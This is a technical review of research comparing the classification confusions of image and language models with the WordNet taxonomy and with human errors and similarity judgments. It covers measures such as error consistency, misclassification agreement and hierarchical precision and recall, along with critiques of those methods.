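The classifiers' confusions followed WordNet more closely than they followed visual similarity. Shuffling the class names in WordNet removed the link between semantic and visual similarity, so the link depended on the actual taxonomy.

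The baselines make the results look weaker than they are. They are above zero only because the analysis pairs each class with itself as well as with the other 99, and every measure ranks those 100 pairs near the top. A partial correlation can remove this effect. It estimates the link between $x$ and $y$ when a third quantity $z$ stays fixed:

$$r_{xy\cdot z}=\frac{r_{xy}-r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}$$

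The baseline measure has a correlation of 0.17 with semantic similarity and 0.21 with confusion. Controlling for it therefore lowers the correlation between semantic similarity and confusion only slightly, from 0.39 to 0.37.

The same formula can address the main question, although Brust and Denzler don't use it this way. If $z$ is visual similarity, the link between semantic similarity and confusion falls from 0.39 to about 0.36. The 0.36 is approximate because they counted confusion as a fifth visual measure when they calculated the table's 0.23.

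At face value, this means that the networks confused related classes for reasons that had little to do with looks. Brust and Denzler attribute the stronger link with WordNet to the networks' capacity for abstraction. However, their correction for appearance is unreliable because they measured appearance poorly. The five visual measures had an average correlation of 0.17 with one another, compared with 0.89 for the five semantic ones. Shifting a picture by one pixel can noticeably change its pixel difference from another picture, even though it looks the same to a person.

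A network can respond to shapes and textures that measures of visual similarity miss. If related classes share those shapes and textures, WordNet will predict the network's confusions better than the visual measures do, even if the network has learned only appearance.

The largest disagreements between visual and semantic similarity all involved the class "forest". Its pictures looked like those of several animals, because people usually photograph those animals with trees behind them. This resembles the background effect that Deselaers and Ferrari found and the colour-based groupings that others have seen in image networks.

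### Similarity in a network's own weights

A network's final layer offers a different measure of similarity. It has a list of weights $w_i$ for each class, and it scores a picture by multiplying these weights by the picture's features $x$ and adding up the results, so that $z_i=w_i\cdot x$ (ignoring a constant that some networks add). The weights act as a template for the class. Mopuri, Shaj and Babu (2020), in *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"*, compared two classes by the angle between their templates:

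$$\text{sim}(i,j)=\frac{w_i\cdot w_j}{\lVert w_i\rVert\,\lVert w_j\rVert}$$

In GoogLeNet, an image network trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, 95% of pairs scored below 0.1. Mopuri and colleagues altered pictures very slightly to make the network change its answer, which usually moved its second choice into first place. Some of the new answers were distant in WordNet but had similar templates. For example, the network mistook a brain coral for a jackfruit, which also has a bumpy surface. It also confused eggnog with a mixing bowl, a pair that scored 0.25, presumably because pictures of eggnog nearly always include a bowl. They note that such cases are uncommon and that a network's top answers are generally both related and similar in appearance.

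Filus, Romaszewski and Żarski (2025), in *Semantic Depth Matters*, used these templates to ask how many of a network's confusions its own similarities explain. They trained eight networks on Mini-ImageNet, a set of 100 ImageNet classes, and analysed each one as follows:

1. Compute the similarity between the templates of every two classes.
2. Divide the classes into clusters, or treat them all as one cluster. Within each cluster, keep the strongest set of links that connects every class without forming a loop.
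3. Build a second graph in the same way from the confusion matrix.
4. Count the links that appear in both graphs.

If $E_c$ is the set of links in the confusion graph and $E_w$ the set in the template graph, the share of confusions that similarity explains is

$$\frac{|E_c\cap E_w|}{|E_c|}$$

Dividing by $|E_w|$ instead gives the share of similarities that lead to confusions. Without clustering, each graph has 99 of the 4,950 possible links, so two unrelated graphs would share about 2% of their links by chance. The researchers also tried a looser version, which counts a confusion as explained if any path in the template graph joins the two classes. This version is informative only with several clusters, because a single connected graph has a path between every pair of classes, which makes the score 100% every time.

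They then measured how specific each network's similarities were. The depth of a link between two classes is the WordNet level of their lowest common ancestor (LCA), where the top concept is level 1. The LCA of two dog breeds is "dog" (level 14) or something deeper. The LCA of a golden retriever and a garbage truck is "whole" (level 4), and the LCA of either one and a coral reef is "object" (level 3). A network's semantic depth is the average depth of its links. Without clustering, it ranged from 7.1 to 7.6 for the eight networks, compared with about 8.5 for graphs built from WordNet itself.

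Filus and colleagues report that the share of explained confusions rises with semantic depth, though they only plot each network's share and don't list the numbers. They report a clearer trend for the share of similarities that lead to confusions. The evidence for a trend is weak, since there are only eight networks and their depths differ by about half a level. The researchers also don't compare these depths with those of random graphs over the same classes, so it is hard to judge how high an average depth of 7 is.

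There is a simple reason to expect confusions to follow the templates. The gap between two classes' scores is

$$z_i-z_j=(w_i-w_j)\cdot x$$

When two templates are almost the same, the gap between their scores is small for nearly every picture, and a minor change in the picture can reverse it. The agreement between templates and confusions therefore lets us predict a network's errors without test images, but it doesn't explain why the templates became similar.

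Individual links suggest that the networks relied heavily on appearance and surroundings. One network linked coral reefs with rock beauties, which are reef fish, and with boletes, which are mushrooms that can grow in coral-like clumps. Another linked toucans with green mambas. Filus and colleagues suggest that this is because both animals have green markings and live in similar habitats.

Their most telling result comes from DINOv2, which other researchers had trained on images without class labels. Because it had no templates, Filus and colleagues compared the average features of each class. Its semantic depth was 7.7, slightly higher than that of any of the eight networks trained with labels. They found this surprising because nothing in its training required it to learn categories. The result suggests that regularities in pictures are enough to produce fairly specific taxonomic similarities.

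If the groups come from the pictures, different networks should form similar groups. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) supports this, finding that related classes form local groups in the final-layer weights of many networks with different designs, although the exact order of neighbours varies.

The similarities also change during training. *Inspecting Training Dynamics of Similarity Development in Supervised Vision Networks* (Filus and Żarski, 2025) followed six networks through 400 passes over the training images. The most similar templates moved closer together for about the first 15 passes in conventional image networks and the first 40 in vision transformers, then moved apart as the networks learned to distinguish the classes. During the first phase, the templates also came to match WordNet much more closely. The paper reports that the networks' mistakes still continued to improve with time,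 so a network that separates its templates doesn't necessarily make worse mistakes.

### Building a tree from the confusions

Researchers can also grow a tree from the confusion matrix, as the study of worn sensors did, and compare it with a human one. Kang and Lin (2021), in *Computing Class Hierarchies from Classifiers*, start from the same averaged confusion rates, but their procedure can join more than two classes at once:

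1. Find the highest confusion rate between any two classes, and set a tolerance $\delta$ equal to a fraction of it, such as a tenth.
2. Mark two classes for merging if their rate is above zero and within $\delta$ of the highest rate that either of them has with any class.
3. Merge the marked pairs into groups. Three classes form one group only if all three pairs qualify.
4. Set the confusion rate between two groups to the average over their members, and repeat until one group remains.

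In the researchers' example with six classes, numbered 0 to 5, the highest confusion rate is 0.11, between classes 0 and 1, so the tolerance is 0.011. Classes 2, 3 and 4 are confused with each other at rates of 0.075 to 0.08 and form a group. Class 0 could merge with class 1 (0.11) or class 5 (0.105), but the model never confuses 1 with 5. The procedure therefore joins 0 with 1 first and adds 5 in the next round. In another version of the procedure, class 0 can have two parents.

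Kang and Lin applied this procedure to two networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. Both trees matched WordNet's arrangement of eight classes: airplanes, cars, cats, deer, dogs, horses, ships and trucks. The exceptions were birds and frogs. ResNet10 (93.6% accuracy) confused frogs with birds often enough for the procedure to pair them. The more accurate WideResNet28 (97.6%) kept frogs apart from the other animals, which is closer to WordNet's arrangement.

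The mismatch could arise because frogs and birds look alike in tiny pictures or share backgrounds, or it could be noise. WideResNet28 made about 240 errors on 10,000 test pictures, or roughly five for each of the 45 pairs of classes, so a few pictures could change a class's place in the tree. This problem gets worse as models improve, because they make fewer errors to build a tree from.

A mismatch can also mean that the model groups classes by a different kind of relationship. Kang and Lin tested a classifier that guessed people's native languages from recordings of their English. The tree paired Hindi with Telugu and put Chinese, Japanese and Korean on a separate branch. The researchers consider this a good result, partly because Hindi and Telugu are both languages of India. But Hindi is related by descent to English, not to Telugu, and Chinese, Japanese and Korean belong to three different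 families. The classifier had grouped accents that sound alike, so its tree fits the geography of the languages but not their descent.

The choice of algorithm also affects the tree. An earlier method compares two classes by their whole rows in the confusion matrix instead of by how often the model confuses them. Applied to the same ResNet10 network, it gave a tree that Kang and Lin call "hard to justify". They may be right, but if researchers choose an algorithm because its trees look sensible, those trees will tend to agree with human ones whatever the model has learned. Researchers would need to fix the algorithm in advance and compare its tree with trees from shuffled confusions, as in a permutation test.

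### Near misses that come from the labels

Ambiguous pictures and faulty labels can also produce near misses. *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) reviews every apparent mistake that a large image network made on 20,000 ImageNet pictures. The title refers to a picture of an unbaked bagel, labelled "dough", that the network classified as a bagel.

Five reviewers examined 676 apparent mistakes. In 298 cases (44%), they decided that the network was right, the answer was unclear, or the original label was faulty. One picture labelled "bee" showed a bee-fly, which is a kind of fly, and the network had answered "fly". The person who labelled the picture had made the mistake, but a confusion matrix would count it as the network's. People also tend to mix up close relatives, so their labelling errors can make a model's confusions look more taxonomic than they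 are.

The reviewers sorted the remaining 378 mistakes by type:

| Type of mistake | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Two similar classes | 64.0% | A wall clock taken for a sundial |
| The object has no class of its own, so the network named a similar one | 14.3% | A chinchilla taken for a hamster |
| Misleading surroundings or other weak cues | 13.8% | A desktop computer named in a picture that shows only the rest of the desk |
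| An unusual example of its class | 7.9% | A stove taken for a hamper |

Most of the real mistakes were therefore also near misses, so label errors can't account for the whole pattern. But the reviewers judged similarity by both kind and appearance, so their result doesn't favour either explanation. Their judgments only partly followed WordNet. When two classes had the same parent, the reviewers put 80.9% of the mistakes between them in the first category, compared with 54.3% when the classes were three levels apart. They considered a goblet and a vase similar although WordNet places them four levels apart.

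The mistakes were also spread thinly across pairs of classes. Most confused pairs occurred only once or twice, and the most common ones, such as American chameleon and green lizard, occurred five times. These counts were too low to build a reliable tree of 1,000 classes from the confusion matrix.

Vasudevan and colleagues found another source of false near misses. The training set contained exact copies of 797 test pictures, each with a different label from the one in the test set. Most of these pictures showed classes that are hard to tell apart, such as similar dog breeds, or fitted more than one label. A network that had memorised the training label would be marked wrong on the test picture, often by a short distance.

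Label problems can also create false confusions between distant classes. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (Peychev, Müller and colleagues, 2024) automated this kind of review and applied it to 962 networks. In one example, a picture shows an ox in front of a barn and a fence, but its only label is "ox". If a network answers "barn", the answer counts as a confusion between an animal and a building, although it is correct. Such missing labels explained up to 60% of a network's errors. Other errors came from overlapping classes, such as "tusker", which includes every African elephant with tusks. Correcting the labels could therefore make a network's confusions look more or less taxonomic, depending on which problem is more common.

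After removing these cases, Peychev and colleagues found that confusions between similar classes made up as much as 88% of the remaining errors on living things, but at most 50% on artifacts. Misleading surroundings played a larger part in errors on artifacts. This fits the earlier finding that objects defined by function vary most in appearance. But the researchers grouped classes by whether an untrained person could reasonably confuse them, so these figures also don't separate classes that are related from classes that look alike.

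The most thorough check of ImageNet's labels so far is *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), which covers all 50,000 pictures in the validation set, the part researchers normally use for testing. It found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, including those of the 3.8% of pictures that show nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. A third of the pictures needed more than one label. One snake labelled as a Saharan horned viper was actually a sidewinder, an American species that has evolved to look almost the same. The annotators confirmed this by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

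Networks also learn to repeat labelling errors. In the study by Volkov and colleagues, 4,150 pictures had a wrong original label and at least one correct class. The published accuracies imply that EVA-02, the most accurate network tested, gave a correct answer on about a third of these pictures and the original wrong label on at least another third. With the original labels, a confusion matrix would list the first group as errors and the second as correct answers. Correcting the labels changes how these answers are counted, even though EVA-02's overall accuracy was almost the same with the original labels (91.3%) and the new ones (91.4%).

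Wrong labels are especially common among the pictures that models fail on. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that 36% to 44% of the pictures in ImageNet-Hard have a wrong label. ImageNet-Hard contains only pictures that were misclassified by every model its creators tried. A confusion matrix has the same problem, because its off-diagonal entries count only the pictures on which the model and the label disagree.

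## Comparing a model's confusions with people's

Human errors and a taxonomy are different standards for judging a model's confusions, and a model can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, someone labelled ImageNet's picture of a bee-fly "bee", though bees and bee-flies belong to different orders of insects. A network that gave the same answer would be wrong by the taxonomy, but it would be making a very human mistake. People can make such mistakes even when they know the taxonomy: someone who sees a fin in the water may take a dolphin for a shark while knowing that dolphins are mammals.

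A formal tree may also not match how anyone thinks. ImageNet's branch from mammal to husky passes through "placental", a category that few people would use to sort animals. Comparing a model's errors with people's avoids having to choose a tree. But people make few errors on clear photographs, and those errors differ between people and depend on how long they look.

### Error consistency

The simplest comparison asks whether two observers get the same pictures wrong. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, call their measure of this error consistency. Suppose a person and a model each label 200 pictures, each makes 20 errors, and 11 of those errors are on the same pictures:

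| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 171 | 9 |
| Person wrong | 9 | 11 |

They are both right or both wrong on 182 pictures, or 91%. That sounds like close agreement, but two observers who are usually right will agree on most pictures anyway. If their errors are independent, the expected agreement is

$$c_{\text{exp}}=p_1p_2+(1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are their accuracies. Here it is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. Error consistency is the observed agreement beyond chance, as a share of the most there could be:

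$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}=\frac{0.91-0.82}{1-0.82}=0.5$$

A score of 0 means that the observers share as many errors as chance would produce, and 1 means that they get exactly the same pictures wrong. In this example, the observers share 11 errors, while chance alone would give 2.

Geirhos and colleagues applied the measure to an earlier experiment in which people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories, such as car, dog or chair. The networks chose among ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so the researchers used WordNet to combine these into the same 16 categories. Some of the pictures combined one object's shape with another's texture. For these pictures, the average scores were:

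| Pair | Error consistency |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.331 |
| AlexNet and a person | 0.080 |
| ResNet-50 and a person | 0.068 |
| CORnet-S and a person | 0.066 |
| CORnet-S and ResNet-50 | 0.711 |

CORnet-S was designed to resemble the primate visual system, but its errors were far closer to those of an ordinary image network than to people's. More accurate networks matched people better on silhouettes, but not on these pictures or on line drawings. The researchers conclude that people and networks very probably use different strategies.

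The size of the gap is hard to interpret from the table alone, because two observers with different accuracies can't reach a score of 1. On silhouettes, people were right 75% of the time on average and networks 54%. Two observers with those accuracies must disagree on at least 21% of pictures, so their score can't exceed 0.56. If one were right 80% of the time and the other 20%, the limit would be 0.12. The formula corrects for chance agreement but doesn't remove this limit, so a low score can mean that one observer found the task much harder. Studies that report error consistency should also report both accuracies.

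A high score wouldn't prove that two observers work in the same way either. Geirhos and colleagues treat shared errors as necessary but not sufficient for a shared strategy. Some pictures are so dark or cluttered that any observer would struggle with them.

Error consistency ignores which wrong answer an observer gave, which is its main weakness for questions about concepts. In the first example, the 11 shared errors would count as agreement even if the person called all of those animals cats and the model called them all books.

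### Agreement on the wrong answer

Xu, Bikakis and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems*, propose two measures that use the wrong answers themselves. Misclassification agreement considers only the pictures that both observers get wrong, and asks how often they give the same wrong answer:

$$\text{MA}=\frac{\tilde p_o-\tilde p_e}{1-\tilde p_e}\qquad\qquad \tilde p_e=\sum_i \hat p_i^{(A)}\,\hat p_i^{(B)}$$

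$\tilde p_o$ is the share of these pictures on which the answers match, and $\hat p_i^{(A)}$ is how often observer A gives answer $i$ on them. Suppose two observers misidentify the same 20 pictures of bears, and each answers "cat" for ten and "dog" for ten. If their answers match on 16 pictures, the observed agreement is 0.8. The agreement expected by chance is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, so the score is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

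The chance correction pools all the true classes, so a score can be positive even when two observers agree on individual pictures no more often than chance within each class. Suppose both observers misidentify bears as cats or dogs, and trucks as buses or cars, each choosing at random between the two. With equal numbers of bears and trucks, their answers would match half the time. But each of the four answers makes up a quarter of the total, so the formula sets chance agreement at a quarter, and the score is 0.33. This score reflects the observers' agreement about which classes are close to bears and trucks, which is hardly a fault in a study of concepts, where the neighbouring classes are the point of interest. To test for agreement on individual pictures, an analyst could shuffle each observer's answers within each true class and see whether the score falls.

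Misclassification agreement also ignores how similar two wrong answers are. If a person calls a bear a dog, a model that calls it a cat counts as disagreeing just as much as one that calls it a book. A model could therefore share people's tendency to mistake animals for other animals and still get a low score. Measuring the taxonomic distance between the two wrong answers would solve this, but it would again require choosing a tree.

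Class-level error similarity compares whole patterns of errors, so the two observers don't need to see the same pictures. The calculation starts from two confusion matrices:

1. Remove the correct answers from both matrices.
2. Add 0.5 to every cell, so that an answer nobody gave doesn't count as impossible.
3. Divide each row by its total. This gives the distribution of wrong answers for each true class.
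4. Compare the two observers' distributions for each class, and combine the results.

The comparison in step 4 uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For distributions $P$ and $Q$ with average $M$, it is

$$\text{JSD}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_j P_j\log_2\frac{P_j}{M_j}+\tfrac12\sum_j Q_j\log_2\frac{Q_j}{M_j}$$

It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that have no answers in common. If a person's errors on bears are half "cat" and half "dog" and a model's are all "cat", the divergence is 0.31, leaving out the adjustment in step 2. If the model's errors are all "book", it is 1. The final score is

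$$\text{CLES}=\frac{1}{1+\sum_i w_i\,\text{JSD}_i}$$

where $w_i$ is the number of errors that the two observers made on class $i$.

This measure needs many errors to work well. Suppose there are 16 categories and each observer makes a single error on bears, one answering "cat" and the other "book". The divergence between these answers should be 1, but adding 0.5 to each count reduces it to 0.04. If each observer had made the same error 100 times, it would be 0.89. Two observers therefore look similar on any class where both make few errors, even if their errors differ.

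The weights cause a different problem. They are raw counts, so the score falls as the number of errors grows, even when the patterns stay the same. If the divergence is 0.1 for every class, the score is 0.09 with 100 total errors and 0.01 with 1,000. The score can rank models on one set of pictures, but scores from sets of different sizes shouldn't be compared. A later paper from the same group fixes this by dividing the weights by the total number of errors.

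Xu and colleagues computed these measures and error consistency for models and people on 14 sets of distorted pictures. Broadly, models were most similar to each other, people were less similar to each other, and models and people were least alike. Error consistency and misclassification agreement often gave different results. On badly distorted pictures, many pairs failed on the same pictures but gave different wrong answers. When accuracy was high, some pairs mostly failed on different pictures but gave the same wrong answers on the few that both got wrong. The researchers advise against interpreting either measure alone, or relying on them when accuracy is nearly perfect.

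They also tested whether models with similar errors have similar internal representations. Within a dataset, similarity in errors correlated strongly with similarity in representations. This supports using confusions as evidence of how a model organises its classes, at least when comparing models. They had no recordings of people's brains, so the result doesn't cover comparisons between a model and a person.

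### Comparing errors at the same difficulty

Researchers often blur, fade or otherwise distort pictures to get enough errors from people. But nothing in the settings themselves shows how much blur is as hard to see through as a given amount of noise. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, solve this by measuring every distortion by its effect on people. They first convert each accuracy $a$ into its logit, $\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$, which stretches out differences close to 100%. The difficulty score is then

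$$\Delta=\frac{\bar l_{d}-\bar l_{ud}}{s_{ud}}$$

where $\bar l_d$ and $\bar l_{ud}$ are people's average logits on distorted and undistorted pictures, and $s_{ud}$ is the standard deviation for undistorted ones. The undistorted average was about 2.14, which corresponds to an accuracy of 89%, and the standard deviation was about 0.28. If everyone scored 50% on a distortion, the logit would be 0 and the difficulty score −2.14/0.28, or −7.6.

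A statistical model sorted the distortions into four regimes. In the reference regime, people do about as well as on undistorted pictures. Their accuracy drops moderately in the near regime and much further in the far regime. In the extreme regime they can only guess, so the researchers left it out when comparing models with people.

At near difficulty, people tended to fail on the same pictures and often gave the same wrong answer. The researchers suggest that mild distortion can create a "false lead" by making a picture look like a specific other object. Shared wrong answers were less common at far difficulty. When the contrast was very low, people agreed strongly about which pictures they could recognise but hardly at all about what the others showed, perhaps because fading can hide an object without making it look like anything else.

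The study compared people with 31 models of three types. Convolutional networks scan a picture with small filters, and vision transformers compare patches from across the whole picture. The vision-language models had learned from pictures with text. For each model, Xu and colleagues averaged error consistency and misclassification agreement with people, then divided by the same average for pairs of people. The ranking depended on difficulty:

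| Difficulty | Errors more like people's | Errors less like people's |
|---|---|---|
| Near | Vision-language models, convolutional networks | Vision transformers |
| Far | Vision-language models, vision transformers | Convolutional networks |

The paper's statistical tests and abstract agree with the table, but its introduction swaps the order of convolutional networks and vision transformers. The transformers had the least human-like errors at near difficulty, even though they were often more accurate on clear pictures. Under heavy blur or noise, the convolutional networks' error consistency with people fell almost to zero.

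One possible explanation is that convolutional networks rely on fine texture. A mild distortion leaves texture and shape partly intact, so a network that uses texture and a person who uses shape may still find the same pictures easy. Severe blur removes the texture, so the network fails on pictures that people can still recognise from their outlines.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a network's design, because the models' training also differed. Most of the convolutional networks and transformers learned from ImageNet, whereas the vision-language models learned from other pictures with text. Any of these differences could explain why the vision-language models came closer to people. The transformer group also includes EfficientNet, a convolutional network. None of the 31 models is a large general-purpose model of the kind now in wide use.

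Agreement between people serves as the ceiling, since a model can hardly be expected to match people better than they match each other. The researchers' claim that no model approaches this ceiling largely holds for error consistency, where pairs of people scored higher than nearly every pair of a model and a person. It holds less well for misclassification agreement, because several models came close to the human level at near difficulty. When one of these models and a person both misclassified the same mildly distorted picture, they gave the same wrong answer about as often as two people did.

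This is the most direct evidence so far that some models have human-like confusions, but it reveals little about hierarchies. With only 16 broad categories, the test can't show whether a model that misidentifies an oak is more likely to call it a palm than a rose. The overall ranking also combines where people and models make errors with which wrong answers they give, so a model can do well for reasons unrelated to its concepts. And since people saw each picture only briefly, their errors mostly reflect what they couldn't make out, rather than what they think belongs together.

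### People's judgments of similarity

Asking people directly what belongs together avoids this problem and works on clear pictures. In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three pictures and picks the one that fits least, which implies that the other two are the most similar pair. Lampinen and Greff (2025), in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, give the example of a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people pick the starfish, but most of the vision models they tested pick the cat, because the models rely more on background colour and texture.

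Muttenthaler and colleagues used such judgments to retrain networks so that their similarities came closer to people's. The retraining had three stages:

1. They started with SigLIP, a model trained on images with text, and adjusted its representations to reproduce human choices. The data were 4.7 million answers from 12,340 people about pictures of 1,854 objects. The model's agreement with people rose from 44% to 62%, close to the limit of 67% set by people's disagreement with each other.
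2. The adjusted model sorted ImageNet's pictures into 500 clusters. The researchers drew ten million sets of three, with two pictures from one cluster and one from another, and recorded how likely the model was to choose each pair as the most similar.
3. They trained other networks to reproduce those probabilities.

To test the results, they collected new judgments from 473 people, with five people judging each set of three pictures. A network's score is how often it picks the same picture as the majority. The last column gives the agreement between one person and the majority of the others:

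| Pictures in the set | Networks before retraining | After | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| All from the same category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Two from one category, one from another | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

The standard classifier scored 36% on three different categories, where guessing would score 33%. It was therefore barely better than chance at judging broad relations, although it could separate one category from another well. This gap would not show up in its accuracy at naming pictures.

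The researchers emphasise that networks miss broad relations more than fine ones. Their figures support this for the classifier, which fell 26 percentage points short of people across categories and 20 points short within a category. DINOv2, which learned without class labels, showed the opposite pattern, falling 5 points short across categories and 8 points short within a category. How a network was trained may therefore affect which levels it misses.

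After retraining, the networks scored higher than people on broad relations, but this does not mean that they understood these relations better. A majority vote averages out individual quirks, so a network that learns the typical answer can match the majority more often than a typical person does. The networks' uncertainty also became more human-like. On broad relations, its correlation with people's response times rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5.

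Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two general-purpose models that have since been superseded, did about as well as the stronger networks had done before retraining, or slightly better. Learning from large amounts of text and images had not closed the gap by itself.

The retraining also improved performance on ordinary tasks. Besides the gains in learning from one labelled example, all the networks improved on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that networks tend to misclassify but people handle better, with gains of up to 9.5 percentage points. Accuracy also rose on tests where the new pictures showed different kinds of things from the training pictures, such as unfamiliar breeds within a broader class. These tests measure only accuracy, so they don't show whether the remaining mistakes became more like people's.

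The study also gives some evidence that people's judgments follow WordNet, a formal tree of categories, at the everyday and broad levels. Retraining moved pictures from the same everyday category closer together and pictures from different broad categories further apart, although the researchers never gave the networks these WordNet categories during retraining. But the researchers had chosen levels that fit earlier psychological work, and the result doesn't show that people's judgments follow WordNet at less familiar levels such as "placental".

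These judgments can't show whether networks group things by kind or by appearance, because the instructions allowed people to use either. Someone who picks the starfish may be thinking that foxes and cats are mammals, or that both are furry and have four legs. Agreement with people shows that a network groups things similarly, but not that it uses the same criteria.

### Typical members and category boundaries

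People also treat a robin as a better example of a bird than a penguin, which a taxonomy can't express. Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, tested whether language models capture both the categories and these differences in typicality. They collected 1,049 items in 34 categories from classic psychology experiments by Rosch and others, in which people had rated how typical each item was of its category. They then extracted the vectors (lists of numbers) that more than 40 language models use to represent the same words.

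The researchers clustered the vectors and compared the clusters with the human categories, using a score where 0 is the overlap expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match. Every model beat chance, with an average of about 0.45 for the input vectors and about 0.55 at the best layer. BERT-large, a small model that reads a whole sentence at once, reached 0.60 and matched or beat models 100 times its size. Even Word2Vec and GloVe, which long predate today's language models, did about as well as many newer ones. Broad categories are therefore fairly easy to recover from the way people use words, so finding them in a model is weak evidence of human-like thinking.

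The results for typicality were much weaker. The researchers measured how close each item's vector was to the vector for its category, such as "robin" to "bird", and compared this with people's ratings of how typical the item was. The rank correlation was 0.38 for BERT, but below 0.15 for most models that generate text by predicting the next word. The layers that separated categories best generally matched the typicality ratings even less well. A model could therefore group robins and penguins correctly as birds without reflecting that people consider robins more typical.

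Shani and colleagues see this as a basic difference between how people and language models organise concepts, but their measure limits the evidence for that conclusion. People judged how good an example each item was, but nobody asked the models to do the same. The distance between two word vectors can reflect how people use the words as well as what they mean. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) therefore tries a different measure.

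*Beyond a Bag of Features* starts from the idea that the features a sparse autoencoder extracts from a model might follow human typicality more closely than raw vectors do, so it compares words by those features.

The method also requires access to a model's internals, so Shani and colleagues could not test closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude. A test based on confusions, such as checking whether a model misclassifies penguins more often than robins, would need only the model's answers.

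## Language and vision-language models that answer in words

A vision-language model takes a picture and a question and replies in text, so it isn't limited to a fixed list of names as an image classifier is. It can call a Norway spruce "a conifer" or "pines in the snow". Researchers have to match each reply to a concept in the taxonomy before building a confusion matrix, which would otherwise need a column for everything a model could write. Some replies are also hard to mark as right or wrong, such as "conifer", which is true of a Norway spruce but less specific than the question asked for.

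### Scoring answers that are true but vague

Snæbjarnarson, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy-Aware Evaluation of Vision-Language Models*, score such replies with two existing measures, hierarchical precision and hierarchical recall. Let $A(c)$ be the set that contains a concept $c$ and everything above it in the taxonomy. For a right answer $y$ and a given answer $\hat y$,

$$\text{hP}=\frac{|A(\hat y)\cap A(y)|}{|A(\hat y)|}\qquad\qquad \text{hR}=\frac{|A(\hat y)\cap A(y)|}{|A(y)|}$$

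Precision is the share of the given answer's path that is true. Recall is the share of the right path that the answer covers. Suppose the right path runs from living thing through plant, tree, conifer and spruce to Norway spruce. The path to "conifer" has four concepts, all of them true, so its precision is 4/4. It covers four of the six concepts on the right path, so its recall is 4/6. Other answers compare like this:

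| Answer for a Norway spruce | Precision | Recall | Combined (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conifer | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Plant | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Scots pine | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Oak | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Shark | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.20 |

The last column is the harmonic mean of the other two, precision and recall. For a single answer, it equals Wu-Palmer similarity with depth counted in concepts instead of links. It gives the false answer "oak" a higher score than the true answer "plant", so precision and recall are more useful separately. If precision were the only measure, a model could score well by answering "living thing" every time.

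All of this assumes that the reply has been placed correctly in the taxonomy, which is difficult. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues placed 416 replies about iNaturalist photographs by hand and compared several automatic methods against those placements. Exact matching between replies and labels found the right concept 17.5% of the time. The best method found it 47.1% of the time. It used CLIP, the model trained on images with captions, to rank the labels by their similarity to the reply. It then looked for labels that appeared in the reply word for word, then for shared phrases, and chose a common ancestor when the top candidates were nearly tied.

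The matching method's misses were usually close, with an average precision of 0.79 and recall of 0.82. Close misses are less of a concern for an average score, but they are a problem for a study of confusions. Related species often share a word in their names, as grey seals and harbour seals do, so a wrong label may well be a relative of the right one. Some of the near misses in the final count would then come from the matching rather than the model.

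A more basic problem is that the same study's model scores are impossible under its own definitions of precision and recall. Every species in the iNaturalist taxonomy is at the same depth, so no answer can have a longer path than the correct one, and precision cannot be lower than recall. But the study reports a precision of 0.34 and a recall of 0.69 for GPT-4, and precision is also lower than recall for the other seven models. The definitions are sound, but the model rankings need to be recalculated before anyone relies on them.

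### Specific words against general ones

The same issue arises in text-only language models. Boggust and colleagues worked with three language-model researchers who study how specific a model's answers are. They tested BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, which are now of historical interest, by having each model fill a gap in a sentence, for example with someone's occupation. Earlier tests had compared a few interchangeable words. The researchers instead matched each word in the model's vocabulary to the closest definition in WordNet, which let them compare thousands of words at several levels of generality.

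They found that the models preferred specific answers, as measured by subgraph preference, the share of inputs on which the most probable word on one side beats the most probable word on the other. This measure is hard to interpret when the sides differ in size. Suppose 50 words count as specific and 5 as general, and a model assigns probabilities without regard to specificity. The top word would be a specific one in 50 of 55 cases, or 91%. But a larger side can also lose because its probability is split among more words, as in the earlier example, where three plants with 0.2 each lost to one animal with 0.4.

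Adding up the probabilities along the graph doesn't help here, because a general concept's total then includes everything beneath it and is always at least as high as that of any of its members. A fairer test would keep the probabilities as they are, shuffle which words count as specific, and check how often the words labelled "specific" come out ahead by chance. Comparing each word only with its own parent would also remove the advantage specific words get from being more numerous.

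The study also found that models divided their probability between unrelated occupations, such as lawyer and painter. This doesn't show that they treat the two as similar. If a model hasn't learned what someone did for a living, but can predict from the sentence that an occupation comes next, it makes sense for it to spread its probability over common occupations, as a human who had never heard of the person would. A confusion in a gap-filling task may therefore only mean that the model lacks a fact, whereas one in a picture-naming task may mean that two things look alike.

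### Asking about every level

Researchers can also ask a model that answers in words directly about the levels above its answer. Tan, Qing and Gong (2025), in *The LLM Bottleneck*, turned four image collections into about a million four-choice questions, with a separate question about each image at each level of the taxonomy. For a photograph of an anemone fish, some models chose "anemone fish" at the species level but failed to choose "vertebrate" at a broader level.

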